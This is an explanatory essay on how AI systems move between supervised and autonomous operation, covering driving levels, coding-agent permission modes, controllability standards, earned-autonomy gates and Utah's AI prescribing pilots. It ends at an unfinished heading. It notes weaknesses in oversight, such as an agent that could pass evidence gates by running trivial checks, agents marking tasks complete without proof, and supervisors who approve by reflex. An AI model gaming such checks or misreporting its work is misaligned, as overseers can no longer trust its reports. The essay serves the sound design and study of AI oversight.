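# How AI systems move between supervised and autonomous operation, and how those moves are recorded

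## Levels of autonomy and the human's role at each

An AI system's autonomy level is how much it may do, on a given task at a given time, before a human must approve, watch or act. Many systems can move between levels while in use. A car that drives itself on the motorway returns control to the driver at the exit. A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands, may change level several times in an afternoon.

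A human's role can change while the model and the task stay the same. For example, a programmer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why a program's tests fail and fix the problem. At first, the agent asks for approval before each command. After a dozen harmless commands, the programmer chooses an option that approves the current command and lets the agent continue without asking. The agent edits files and runs tests alone for half an hour, until the programmer notices changes in a file unrelated to the tests. The programmer then stops the agent, sets it back to asking for approval, and asks why it changed that file.

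### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they rank levels by the user's remaining role. To show that this role can vary while everything else stays fixed, they describe five versions of one agent with the same model, tools and computer. In each version, the user asks for help understanding what generative AI has done to the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

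At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the work while the agent helps on demand. For example, the agent offers search queries when the user opens a browser, or completions when the user opens a code editor. It does only what the user has invoked or approved. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the tasks. For example, the agent might read and summarise reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

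That last power may disappear at level 3, where the user is a consultant. The agent plans and executes over longer stretches and asks the user questions, such as which literature to explore further. The user can answer, comment, or pause the agent and request changes, but does not do the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it lacks a password, cannot resolve a failure, or needs approval for a consequential step. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with the format of a final report. A level 3 agent may ask which format the user wants, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a bullet-pointed document and asks for confirmation. They also worry that approvers who have lost interest will approve requests without scrutiny. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

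These labels do not fit the programmer neatly. Someone who answers a prompt before every command is not a level 4 approver, because a level 4 agent asks only at obstacles and consequential steps. A level 1 user approves every action but also makes the plan, which the programmer has left to the agent. A single scale combines two separate questions, who plans and who approves. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) similarly complains that scales for coding agents merge how far one agent may run alone with how many agents a person can coordinate.

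### The driving levels

The engineering association SAE International first issued an older scale, for cars, in 2014. Its 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. At each of these levels the driver must keep watching the road, because the feature can recognise only some of the events it may meet.

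From Level 3, the human no longer has to watch the road. A Level 3 system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise it but stays on call, and must respond to its requests to intervene and to obvious failures, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system needs nobody on call within its conditions, because it can bring the car to a safe state by itself even if the person in the seat is asleep. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises the human's role as "You drive, you monitor" up to Level 2 and "you ride" from Level 4.

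SAE International assigns the human's role by the design of the system, not by what the person is actually doing. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, repeats SAE's advice that a person using a Level 1 or 2 feature is driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. A driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on also still has the role of driver. A level therefore describes what the human is supposed to do, which may be more than the person does.

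The same level number describes different human roles on the two scales. At level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user answers questions throughout the task. A Level 3 driver may look away for most of the trip but must take over all of the driving when asked.

### What a system can do and what it may do

The driving standard assigns levels of automation to a car's features rather than to the car itself. One car may have several features that work at different levels, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. A higher level does not imply better technology. SAE International points out that airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed courses, while a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

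Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose two scales for AI agents, one for what a system can do and one for what its owner allows. The authors work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and the proposal extends the company's existing process for reviewing AI projects. The capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation by itself. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action must have a human's approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. At A4 humans set the goal and the limits beforehand and no longer approve individual steps. (The bottom of the scale is a little odd, since an A1 agent may carry out a small task when called and an A2 agent may not.)

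Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level they will consider. They then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and lower the level if it is not. A system that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

Two systems in use at the company show the result. The first finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It has capability C4 because it can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" from start to finish, but the company runs it at A3 because an unchecked repair can corrupt downstream data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability C3 but works only as an adviser, at A2, because nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could move the data system from A3 to A2 and back as conditions change,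 without reassessing its capability.

Both cases describe a decision and the reasons for it, but neither includes a measurement of whether the lower level prevented any harm. They do show that a C4 system can work at A3 one month and A2 the next, so the level cannot be a property of the model. Someone with authority sets it for a particular task at a particular time. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Even these would apply only to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change in any of them could invalidate the certificate. The agent could also work at any level below the certified maximum.

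### Permission modes in coding agents

For agents built on language models, the level of autonomy is largely a setting in the harness, the software that connects the model to tools and controls which of its actions go ahead. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a parameter of the harness that operators can adjust for each task, tool or company policy. In coding agents, it is mostly set through a permission mode, which determines which actions run without human approval. The table compares the main modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* with their nearest equivalents in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

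| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each action | Manual: only reading runs without a prompt | Read-only with approvals: edits, commands and network access need a yes |
| Routine work runs, the rest needs approval | Accept edits: file edits and common file commands run in the working folder | Auto preset: edits and commands run in the workspace; edits outside it and network access need a yes |
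| Planning only | Plan: the agent explores and writes a plan; edits wait until the user approves it | Read-only, used for discussion and planning |
| Automated checking | Auto: a second model reviews actions in the user's place | Auto-review: a reviewer agent answers the approval requests |
| No checks | Bypass permissions: almost everything runs at once | Full access: no approvals and no technical barrier |

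The programmer's session passed through two of these modes. In Manual mode, a prompt to run a command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and pressing Shift+Tab later returns the session to Manual. Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At that time, Claude Code prompted for approval by default before every file write and command. By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so a programmer who wants the prompts has to choose them.

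Codex has a sandbox and an approval policy, which can be set independently. The sandbox is a technical barrier that limits which files the agent's commands can change and whether they can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask a human. Because the two are separate, the number of prompts is a poor measure of autonomy. In a read-only sandbox with approvals switched off, for example, Codex never asks a human anything, but it can only read files. Claude Code has a comparable mode for automated scripts, which refuses every action that would otherwise need a prompt. An agent in either setting is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, which considers only the user's involvement, but has a low level of autonomy by the definition used here, which also considers how much the system may do.

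Replacing a human reviewer with an automated one raises an agent's autonomy level, even when the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since only the party who answers the agent's requests changes. Because a person no longer decides on those requests, the agent can go further before any human has to act.

### Before, during and after an action

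A human can approve an action beforehand, monitor it while it is under way, or review it afterwards. In Manual mode, the programmer can refuse a command before it does any damage, but has to stop for every harmless one too. A Level 2 driver monitors the road, and the programmer monitors the terminal in auto mode. Monitoring works only if the human can notice trouble and step in before the harm is done. For review, Anthropic recommends accept-edits mode to people who would rather read the finished changes than approve each one.

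Review protects people only where someone can reverse the action or repair its effects. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process with a coding agent that saves changes to a version-control system, which keeps the earlier versions. The programmer's question about the stray file was a form of review. It came after the edit, but with version control in place, the programmer could still undo it.

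Software can do some of the monitoring. Zhou and colleagues list escalation triggers, along with approval and review, as common patterns. With an escalation trigger, the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, makes it stop and ask for human input. The human can do other work in the meantime, but relies on the signal to fire when it should.

### Why the level changes

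No single level of autonomy suits a whole job, partly because supervision takes attention. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can start a large task and walk away if there is a prompt before every command, and some programmers turned the checks off altogether. Osmani names approval fatigue as the typical failure of this arrangement, since all approvals come to feel alike, and considers it normal to move between closer and looser supervision several times within a task. Errors also do more harm in some places than in others. OpenAI recommends that Codex edit freely in folders under version control and start as read-only elsewhere, and Claude Code still starts in Manual mode by default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Conditions change as well, sometimes within minutes. A system that was fit to drive alone no longer is when the motorway ends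 or heavy snow sets in. At ExxonMobil the change could be slower and towards more autonomy. Once the company is better able to reverse a bad repair job, it can let the data system carry out repairs that the system previously only recommended.

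## What counts as a transition between levels

A transition is a change from one autonomy level to another. A widening gives the system more autonomy, and a narrowing gives it less. The programmer with the failing tests widened the agent's autonomy by letting it continue without asking, and later narrowed it by making it ask for approval again.

Other events in that session, such as each approval of a single command and the order to stop, also changed what the agent did next. They resemble transitions, so a definition has to distinguish them from changes of level.

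### Who holds the controls

Much of the vocabulary comes from TS 8200, a technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC titled *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It describes control in terms of control points, the parts of a system's interface where someone can act on it. A control point may be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The controller is an authorised human or some other external agent. A controller takes over a set of control points in an engagement and releases a set in a disengagement. Together, the two make up a transfer of control, in which one controller replaces another.

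When the programmer switches from Manual to auto mode, the approval prompt is the control point. The programmer releases it, and the second model, which reviews actions in auto mode, takes it over. ISO/IEC adds that a transfer does not require anyone to use the controls. For example, a driver can take back the wheel and keep the car on the same course.

A transition between levels is a change in a system's autonomy level, whether or not the controller also changes. When one engineer relieves another at the end of a shift, the controller changes, but there is no transition because the system still needs the same approvals. When a programmer switches to accept-edits mode, there is a transition because the agent no longer needs the programmer's approval to edit files. Nobody takes over that approval, unless a fixed rule in the harness counts as a controller.

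Responsibility may also stay where it was. *BATON* (2026), a dataset of everyday driving with video of the road and the cabin, includes switches in both directions between manual and assisted driving. Because the assistance is at Level 2, the driver must supervise throughout, and neither switch transfers legal or full physical control. (In *BATON*, "handover" means only the switch to assistance, and "takeover" the switch back. Here, a handover is the process by which control passes in either direction, including the time it takes.)

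### How a state changes

ISO/IEC distinguishes three ways a system's state can change. A controller can change it through an operation the system provides, as the programmer does by pressing Shift+Tab. The system can change its own state when defined conditions hold. For example, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return once the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in total. An external event can also force the change, as when a laptop's battery runs out.

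A transition may be initiated by the user, the operator (the organisation that runs the system), the developer, the system itself or an outside event. The operator can intervene while a session is running. According to Anthropic, a session leaves auto mode when an administrator's order to disable the mode arrives. The developer can also turn auto mode off from its own servers.

The trigger is the condition or act that starts the transition. ISO/IEC distinguishes sufficient conditions, which cause a transition by themselves, from necessary ones, which must hold but do not guarantee a transition. For example, model support is necessary for entering auto mode. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework in which an agent gains autonomy one skill at a time. Evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation are both necessary for promotion. A decline in quality is sufficient for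 demotion, which the system carries out without waiting for anyone.

The same condition may cause a transition in one setting and not in another. When a programmer is at the terminal, three blocked actions in a row bring back the prompts. In an automated script, there may be nobody to prompt. In that case, according to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, so three blocks in a row cause no transition.

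Once something triggers a change of state, the system starts the internal operations the new state needs. ISO/IEC warns that this step can be too brief to record easily. A period of adaptation may follow. For example, after a car speeds up, its stability system adjusts until the higher speed is steady.

If the system fails to reach the intended state, it can revert to the original one, then either try again or stay there. Reverting is sensible after a failed change of settings, but not for a car at the end of a motorway, which has to leave its original state. Such a system needs a fallback for when it must give up control and no human responds. ISO/IEC defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions, for instance because a connection has failed. A system in that state may not be able to obey an order to narrow its autonomy.

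A failed attempt is not a transition. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) likewise restricts its framework to changes that actually happen. If a car signals its driver to take over and the driver does nothing, there has been a trigger and a request but no transition, because the car is still driving.

### A coding session as a state machine

A finite state machine is a model with a fixed number of states and a set of transitions between them. The coding agent can be modeled as one with three states: manual, accept edits and auto. The table lists some of its transitions and the attributes needed to describe each.

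| From | To | Initiator | Trigger | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Auto | User | After a dozen harmless commands, the programmer picks "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Whole session | Until the next switch or pause |
| Auto | Manual | User | The programmer sees a stray edit and presses Shift+Tab | Whole session | Until the next switch |
| Auto | Manual (prompts return) | System | Three blocks in a row, or twenty in total | Whole session | Until the user approves the prompted action |
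| Manual | Accept edits | User | The programmer prefers to review finished changes and presses Shift+Tab | File edits and common file commands in the working folder | Until the next switch |
| Accept edits | Auto | User | The programmer picks "Yes, and switch to auto mode" at a command prompt | Whole session | Until the next switch or pause |

The system can move from auto to Manual in two ways. If the programmer switches with a keypress, the approval prompts continue until someone switches again. The system can also pause auto on its own, and a single approval ends that pause. A record that lists only the two levels would look the same for both events.

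Lu and colleagues classify driving transitions by fewer attributes. They first consider who started the transition and whether the driver or the automation is in control afterwards, which gives four combinations. They then split the two driver-initiated combinations into optional and mandatory, making six types. A driver who takes the wheel for pleasure belongs to a different type from one who has to. Their scheme omits duration and scope, the part of the work that the new level covers. Both are more important for software agents. In *The Digital Apprentice*, for instance, each skill has its own state machine, so an agent may gain autonomy on one skill while losing it on another.

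Duration can also depend on something nobody chose. If a user in auto mode tells the agent not to push code to a shared repository, the reviewing model blocks any attempt until the user lifts the ban. But the model finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the ban can disappear when the harness compresses a long conversation and removes the message containing it. The agent's autonomy then widens, possibly without the user knowing.

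The names of two modes do not always show whether a switch between them increases or reduces supervision. A session in Manual mode may have a broad rule that lets every shell command run without approval. Claude Code drops such rules when the session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. In that session, switching from Manual to auto adds a reviewer for shell commands that previously ran without one. The starting and ending states of a transition therefore have to include the rules in force.

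Some states last only a moment because the user is passing through them to reach another. Shift+Tab moves through the modes in a fixed order, so a programmer returning from accept edits to Manual passes through plan mode and auto mode. A log of every mode change would contain three transitions where the programmer meant one. ISO/IEC recommends that designers choose states that last long enough for people to test and operate on them. *BATON* handles a similar problem in driving data by removing short, unstable episodes and merging the stretches on either side before it extracts transitions. Removing brief states makes the counts more meaningful, but an agent working during those keypresses could still start an action in a more permissive mode.

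### Single approvals and standing approvals

Approving one action is normally not a transition. The programmer answers the approval prompt but leaves it in place, so the agent must ask again before the next command. If each approval counted as a brief increase in autonomy that ended with the command, Manual mode would consist entirely of transitions, two for every command, and the word would no longer mean a change in the human's role.

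In some other states, approving a prompt does change the level. When repeated blocks have paused auto mode, approving the prompted action also resumes auto mode. In plan mode, approving the plan ends planning and moves the session to the mode the chosen answer specifies.

Clicking "don't ask again" is a transition, even though the session stays in Manual mode. In Anthropic's example, the programmer sees a prompt to run a project's tests with `npm test`. One answer approves the command and stores a rule that lets later commands beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. If the programmer approves a line that chains several commands, one click can save up to five rules.

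This widening is narrow in scope but may last for years. According to Anthropic, approval of a shell command is permanent for that project and command, while approval of a file edit expires at the end of the session. A programmer who returns to the project after a month will see Manual mode on the status bar but get fewer prompts than a newcomer.

### Subagents and new models

An agent may start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task. This counts as a transition only if the subagent works at a different level from its parent. In Claude Code, a subagent inherits its parent's permission mode unless its definition file specifies another, so handing work to a subagent is not a transition by default.

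A parent agent in Manual mode can start a subagent whose file specifies auto mode. Anthropic allows this where auto mode is available, but does not let such a subagent bypass permissions altogether. This counts as a transition because the delegated part of the task moves to a more autonomous level while the subagent runs. The initiator is harder to identify, because the parent started the subagent but a human may have written the file weeks earlier. It seems best to record the parent as the initiator and the file as the source of its authority.

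*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the power to delegate as part of the level. On its scale, an actor at A3 may take consequential actions alone within set limits, and an actor at A4 may also delegate limited authority to subordinates. The transition then happens when the parent reaches A4, and each later delegation only uses a power the parent already has. This account does not fit the parent in Manual mode, whose subagent has more freedom than the parent.

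A subagent that reports to its parent agent may appear well supervised on a scale like that of Feng and colleagues, in which the "user" can be a human or an AI. Under the definition used here, approval from another agent does not count as human approval.

Replacing the model with a better one is not in itself a transition, because it changes only the agent's capability, which Zheng and colleagues keep separate from permission.

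A harness can tie the starting mode to the model. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 do not support auto mode, so Claude Code starts their sessions in Manual. If a programmer who has never chosen a starting mode switches from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, the next terminal session can start in auto mode because the default now takes effect, even though the settings file is unchanged. This is a widening of autonomy that the programmer started, perhaps without meaning to. Anthropic's change of default had a similar effect for customers on plans that had previously started in Manual.

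### Stopping and shutting down

The agent was still in auto mode after the programmer stopped it over the stray edit, so a new instruction would have set it to work again on the same terms. Its level of autonomy did not drop until the switch to Manual a moment later.

A shutdown is a transition if it interrupts work that someone still has to do, because it narrows what the system may do to nothing and leaves the rest to the human. Closing the program after the task is finished is not a transition, because there is no longer any work on which the system has a level. ISO (2023) includes "off" among the states in a specification for automated driving, alongside standby, normal operation and a state in which the system requests a fallback, so switching off is a transition between states in that specification.

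For some machines, shutting down safely takes several steps. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposed compliance scheme for AI systems, gives the example of a robot that lifts patients. When a safety rule requires the scheme to reduce the robot's authority, the robot first enters a mode with fewer capabilities. Before losing any more authority, it continues its current movement until it reaches a safe position with the patient supported. It then sends a qualified operator a request to take over, along with its current state and the condition that triggered the request. If the operator does not take over in time, the robot makes a controlled stop.

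The reduced mode, the operator's takeover and the stop would each narrow the robot's authority. Finishing the movement does not, because the robot keeps the same authority while it lowers the patient. *ARC-2* bases the protocol partly on the EU's AI Act, which requires a stop procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Cutting the power at the first alarm would narrow the robot's authority sooner, but it could leave the patient in the air.

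### When the supervisor stops paying attention

If the programmer stays in Manual mode but starts approving every prompt without reading it, nobody is checking the commands any more, even though the settings are the same and the agent still has to wait for approval before each command.

This case requires distinguishing two levels. The nominal level is the one that the settings and rules assign, while the effective level depends on the supervision people actually provide. When the programmer stops reading, the nominal level stays at Manual but the effective level becomes more autonomous, so a transition has occurred only in the effective level.

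Lu and colleagues base their account of driving on a similar distinction. Their states describe what the driver and the automation are doing, rather than what they should be doing. In three of the states, the same automation controls both steering and speed. The driver watches the road all the time in State 3, some of the time in State 4, and not at all in State 5. A driver who looks down at a phone moves from State 3 to State 4. Lu and colleagues count this change in monitoring as a transition, even though control of the car has not moved. On SAE International's scale, the feature would remain at Level 2 throughout.

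It is hard to say when an effective transition happens. Lu and colleagues represent the driver's monitoring as a number between 0 and 1, and State 4 covers every value in between, so a driver who glances away from the road once a minute is in the same state as one who glances at it once a minute. ISO/IEC recommends states that qualified people can observe, for instance through system logs, but attention often can't be observed. Still, a definition without effective levels would treat a sleeping supervisor the same as an alert one, although only the alert one could catch a mistake.

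The effective level can also be narrower than the nominal level. For example, a programmer using auto mode may read every command as it appears and interrupt the agent at the first odd one. The effective level stays narrower for as long as the programmer keeps doing this.

A log of settings captures only the nominal level. For the session with the failing tests, it would contain the switch from Manual to auto and back half an hour later. It would not show whether the programmer watched the terminal during that half hour or went to lunch. Cars can record somewhat more. *BATON*, for example, includes cabin video and signals from driver-monitoring systems. A coding agent's log can include every approval the programmer gave, but an approval looks the same whether or not the programmer read the command.

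## Moves toward more autonomy: who grants them and on what evidence

After a dozen harmless commands, the programmer with the failing tests let the agent continue without asking for approval. Nobody else had to agree, and the programmer did not have to check what those commands had done. Other moves toward more autonomy take months and need written approval from a state government.

An AI system can gain autonomy in five main ways. A user can choose a more permissive mode for one session or save a standing rule that applies to later sessions too. An operator can schedule a series of steps, each with less supervision than the last, or set a performance gate, a threshold the system must reach before it gets more autonomy. The developer can make the default more permissive, which affects everyone who has not chosen a setting.

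### Choices and standing rules

A user who picks a mode relies on whatever evidence is at hand. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three customer companies. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but leaves it and checks each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. He decides by weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, without counting the agent's past errors.

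A standing rule remains in effect after the session in which the user saved it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` also allows a Python command that deletes the whole project. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything.

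The 5% and 43% appear to be shares of all active users, since together they nearly reach the 49.5% who had written a rule. If so, almost everyone with a rule had in effect turned off the prompts for shell commands. If they are instead shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of active users had done so. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users also tend to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience.

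According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at least once either used bypass mode, which removes almost all checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These are counts of settings, so the risk behind them is hard to judge. A broad rule does little harm on a disposable virtual machine but could do a lot on a laptop that holds company passwords. Users also approve a rule based only on what they know at the time. A user may allow `python` because the script on the screen looks harmless, but the rule then covers every script the agent writes afterwards.

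### A change of default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had never set a default moved to auto mode and received a notice in the product. Those who had chosen a different default might see a single prompt asking whether to switch, and nothing changed for teams whose administrator had fixed the setting. Auto mode stayed optional for enterprise customers and for people using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Enterprise administrators were to get an email before the change reached their organisations.

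A default change moves many users at once, without each of them deciding to switch. The notice gives them a chance to object, but a session starts in the new mode whether or not the user has read it. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. On a smaller scale, Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

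Anthropic had evidence that the change would make sessions safer. In one experiment, a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

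Both comparisons have weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment on code that was not their own, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project. In the real sessions, users chose their own modes, so differences in users or tasks could account for part of the gap. Both also compare auto mode with typical users, many of whom approve prompts by reflex. A programmer who reads every prompt could be worse off under the new default, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

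A change of default can increase autonomy for one part of a user's work and reduce it for another. Auto mode suspends broad shell rules, so the change added supervision for users who had them, but their file edits no longer needed a human's approval. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, this could apply to nearly half of them.

### Earned autonomy

An agent can gain autonomy through a new default or a careless click, even if it has done nothing well. Under earned autonomy, it gets more freedom only after a record of good work. *The Digital Apprentice* gives a formula for earned autonomy that applies to each skill separately.

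A skill begins in an observation stage, where the agent watches a professional and produces nothing. In the sandbox tier, which comes next, the agent writes drafts and a human reviews all of them. In the draft tier, the agent's outputs are meant for use, but a human approves each one before it has any outside effect. In the autonomous tier, the agent carries out the skill under continuous monitoring, and the human steps in only for exceptions.

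The move into the sandbox needs only a human's authorisation after a set number of observed sessions. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window of consecutive outputs that a human had to correct. The agent moves up a tier only if all of these conditions hold:

- The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
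- The rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- If a validated automatic scorer exists, a set proportion of the outputs reaches a minimum score.
- A human has recorded an explicit authorisation.

For example, suppose each window holds 50 outputs, the ceiling is 5%, and a reviewer corrects 9, 7, 4 and then 2 outputs in successive windows. The correction rate falls from 18% to 4%, so the skill meets the first two conditions. It stays in its tier until it meets the scorer condition, if there is one, and someone signs.

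Read literally, the formula prevents a skill that needed no corrections in any window from ever moving up, because its latest rate of zero is not lower than its earlier rate of zero. This is presumably unintended, and a small change to the first condition would fix it.

The system automatically demotes a skill when the skill's correction rate exceeds a threshold, or when new inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. The skill must then meet all the conditions again, including receiving a new authorisation.

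A low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. *The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges this problem and recommends planting occasional errors to test the reviewer. The problem gets worse in the autonomous tier, where the human looks only at exceptions. Corrections become rare there whatever the quality of the work, so the correction rate is less likely to trigger a demotion. Automatic scores would have to reveal most of any decline in quality.

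The promotion rule is only a proposal. The paper's small pilot tested a different part of the system, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as the judge. When the requests moved to an unfamiliar topic, average quality fell from 0.957 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. It returned to 0.957 after the system switched to another way of generating answers. The paper reports no promotions or demotions in the pilot, and no significance tests of its results.

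### Evidence gates in Soei

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), who work at Intel, propose gates that depend less on an attentive reviewer. Their paper, *Soei*, describes a design for recording what coding agents do. An agent's report that a task is finished still needs proof from an independent check after the last edit, such as compiling the code, running the changed program or running a test. The design has five levels and defines the evidence an agent needs for each.

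| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code for a human to apply | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a human's approval | A log that separates completed edits from failed ones, and a report to the human on how much work went unchecked |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Proof or an explicit warning for every claim of completion, little unchecked work, and no leaked passwords or keys |
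| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Exact tracing of files between sessions, and proof for at least 95% of completion claims |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a set policy | A signed record of origin for each file, a log that can be replayed, and automatic loss of the level if results get worse |

An agent gains a level of autonomy for one class of task when its measured performance meets the requirements for that level. It loses that level automatically if its performance falls below the threshold, for instance after a model upgrade.

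Khan and Kumar K S measured how far one current agent is from passing these gates by analysing 45 sessions in which one developer used the Copilot agent in VS Code between April and October 2026. About 23% of the episodes that changed code ended with no check after the last edit (confidence interval 17% to 36%). The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, but only 42% of those had proof, less than half of what L3 would require.

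Those are baselines, and nobody has yet used the gates to grant or withdraw a level. The prototype could not support the higher gates, because it detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed. A failed test therefore counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S put fixing this first on their list of improvements. The results also come from a single developer, and the first author audited the classifications.

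*The Digital Apprentice* requires a human's signature before an agent is promoted. Soei's gates do not, although an organisation would first have to switch on the separate layer that enforces them. An agent can look better under *The Digital Apprentice* because reviewers have stopped reading, or under Soei's gates because it runs trivial checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks in the Soei data, and the most common check was running the changed program. An agent tuned to pass the gate might run more such checks without writing better code.

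Of these three ways to widen autonomy, the change of default therefore has the most supporting evidence, although individual users did not have to make a decision.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in medicine combines scheduled steps with performance gates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, *Becker's Hospital Review*) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) says the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not treat severe acne or prescribe oral medicines.

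Oversight loosens in three stages. The table is based on ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which relies on the company's own description.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
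| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

Other accounts differ in the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a single physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

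The pilot must reach 100 patients before it can move to the second stage. According to the company, each move between stages also requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The plan's main requirements, a measured record and a human authorisation, are the same as those of the promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the state's permission to twelve months and requires written approval from all parties for any change to the company's plan. The contract also bars Nolla from excluding its liability for harm in its terms of service. A state can waive only its own laws, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the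 system is a medical device that needs federal review.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that such a plan can keep a system under supervision. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot's first phase covers 250 patients and its second the next 1,000, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) requires consistent safety in the first phase before the second can start. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious incidents, and practitioners were still authorising every renewal.

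The state's medical licensing board was not satisfied with that arrangement and in April strongly recommended that the state suspend the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state involved board members in designing the Nolla pilot.

Doctronic's early results also show that whether a system qualifies for more autonomy can depend heavily on who reviews its decisions. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Under Nolla's 95% threshold, the system would fail at the first rate and pass at the second. Whoever sets such a threshold needs to decide in advance which reviewers' judgments will count toward it.

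### How much a clean record proves

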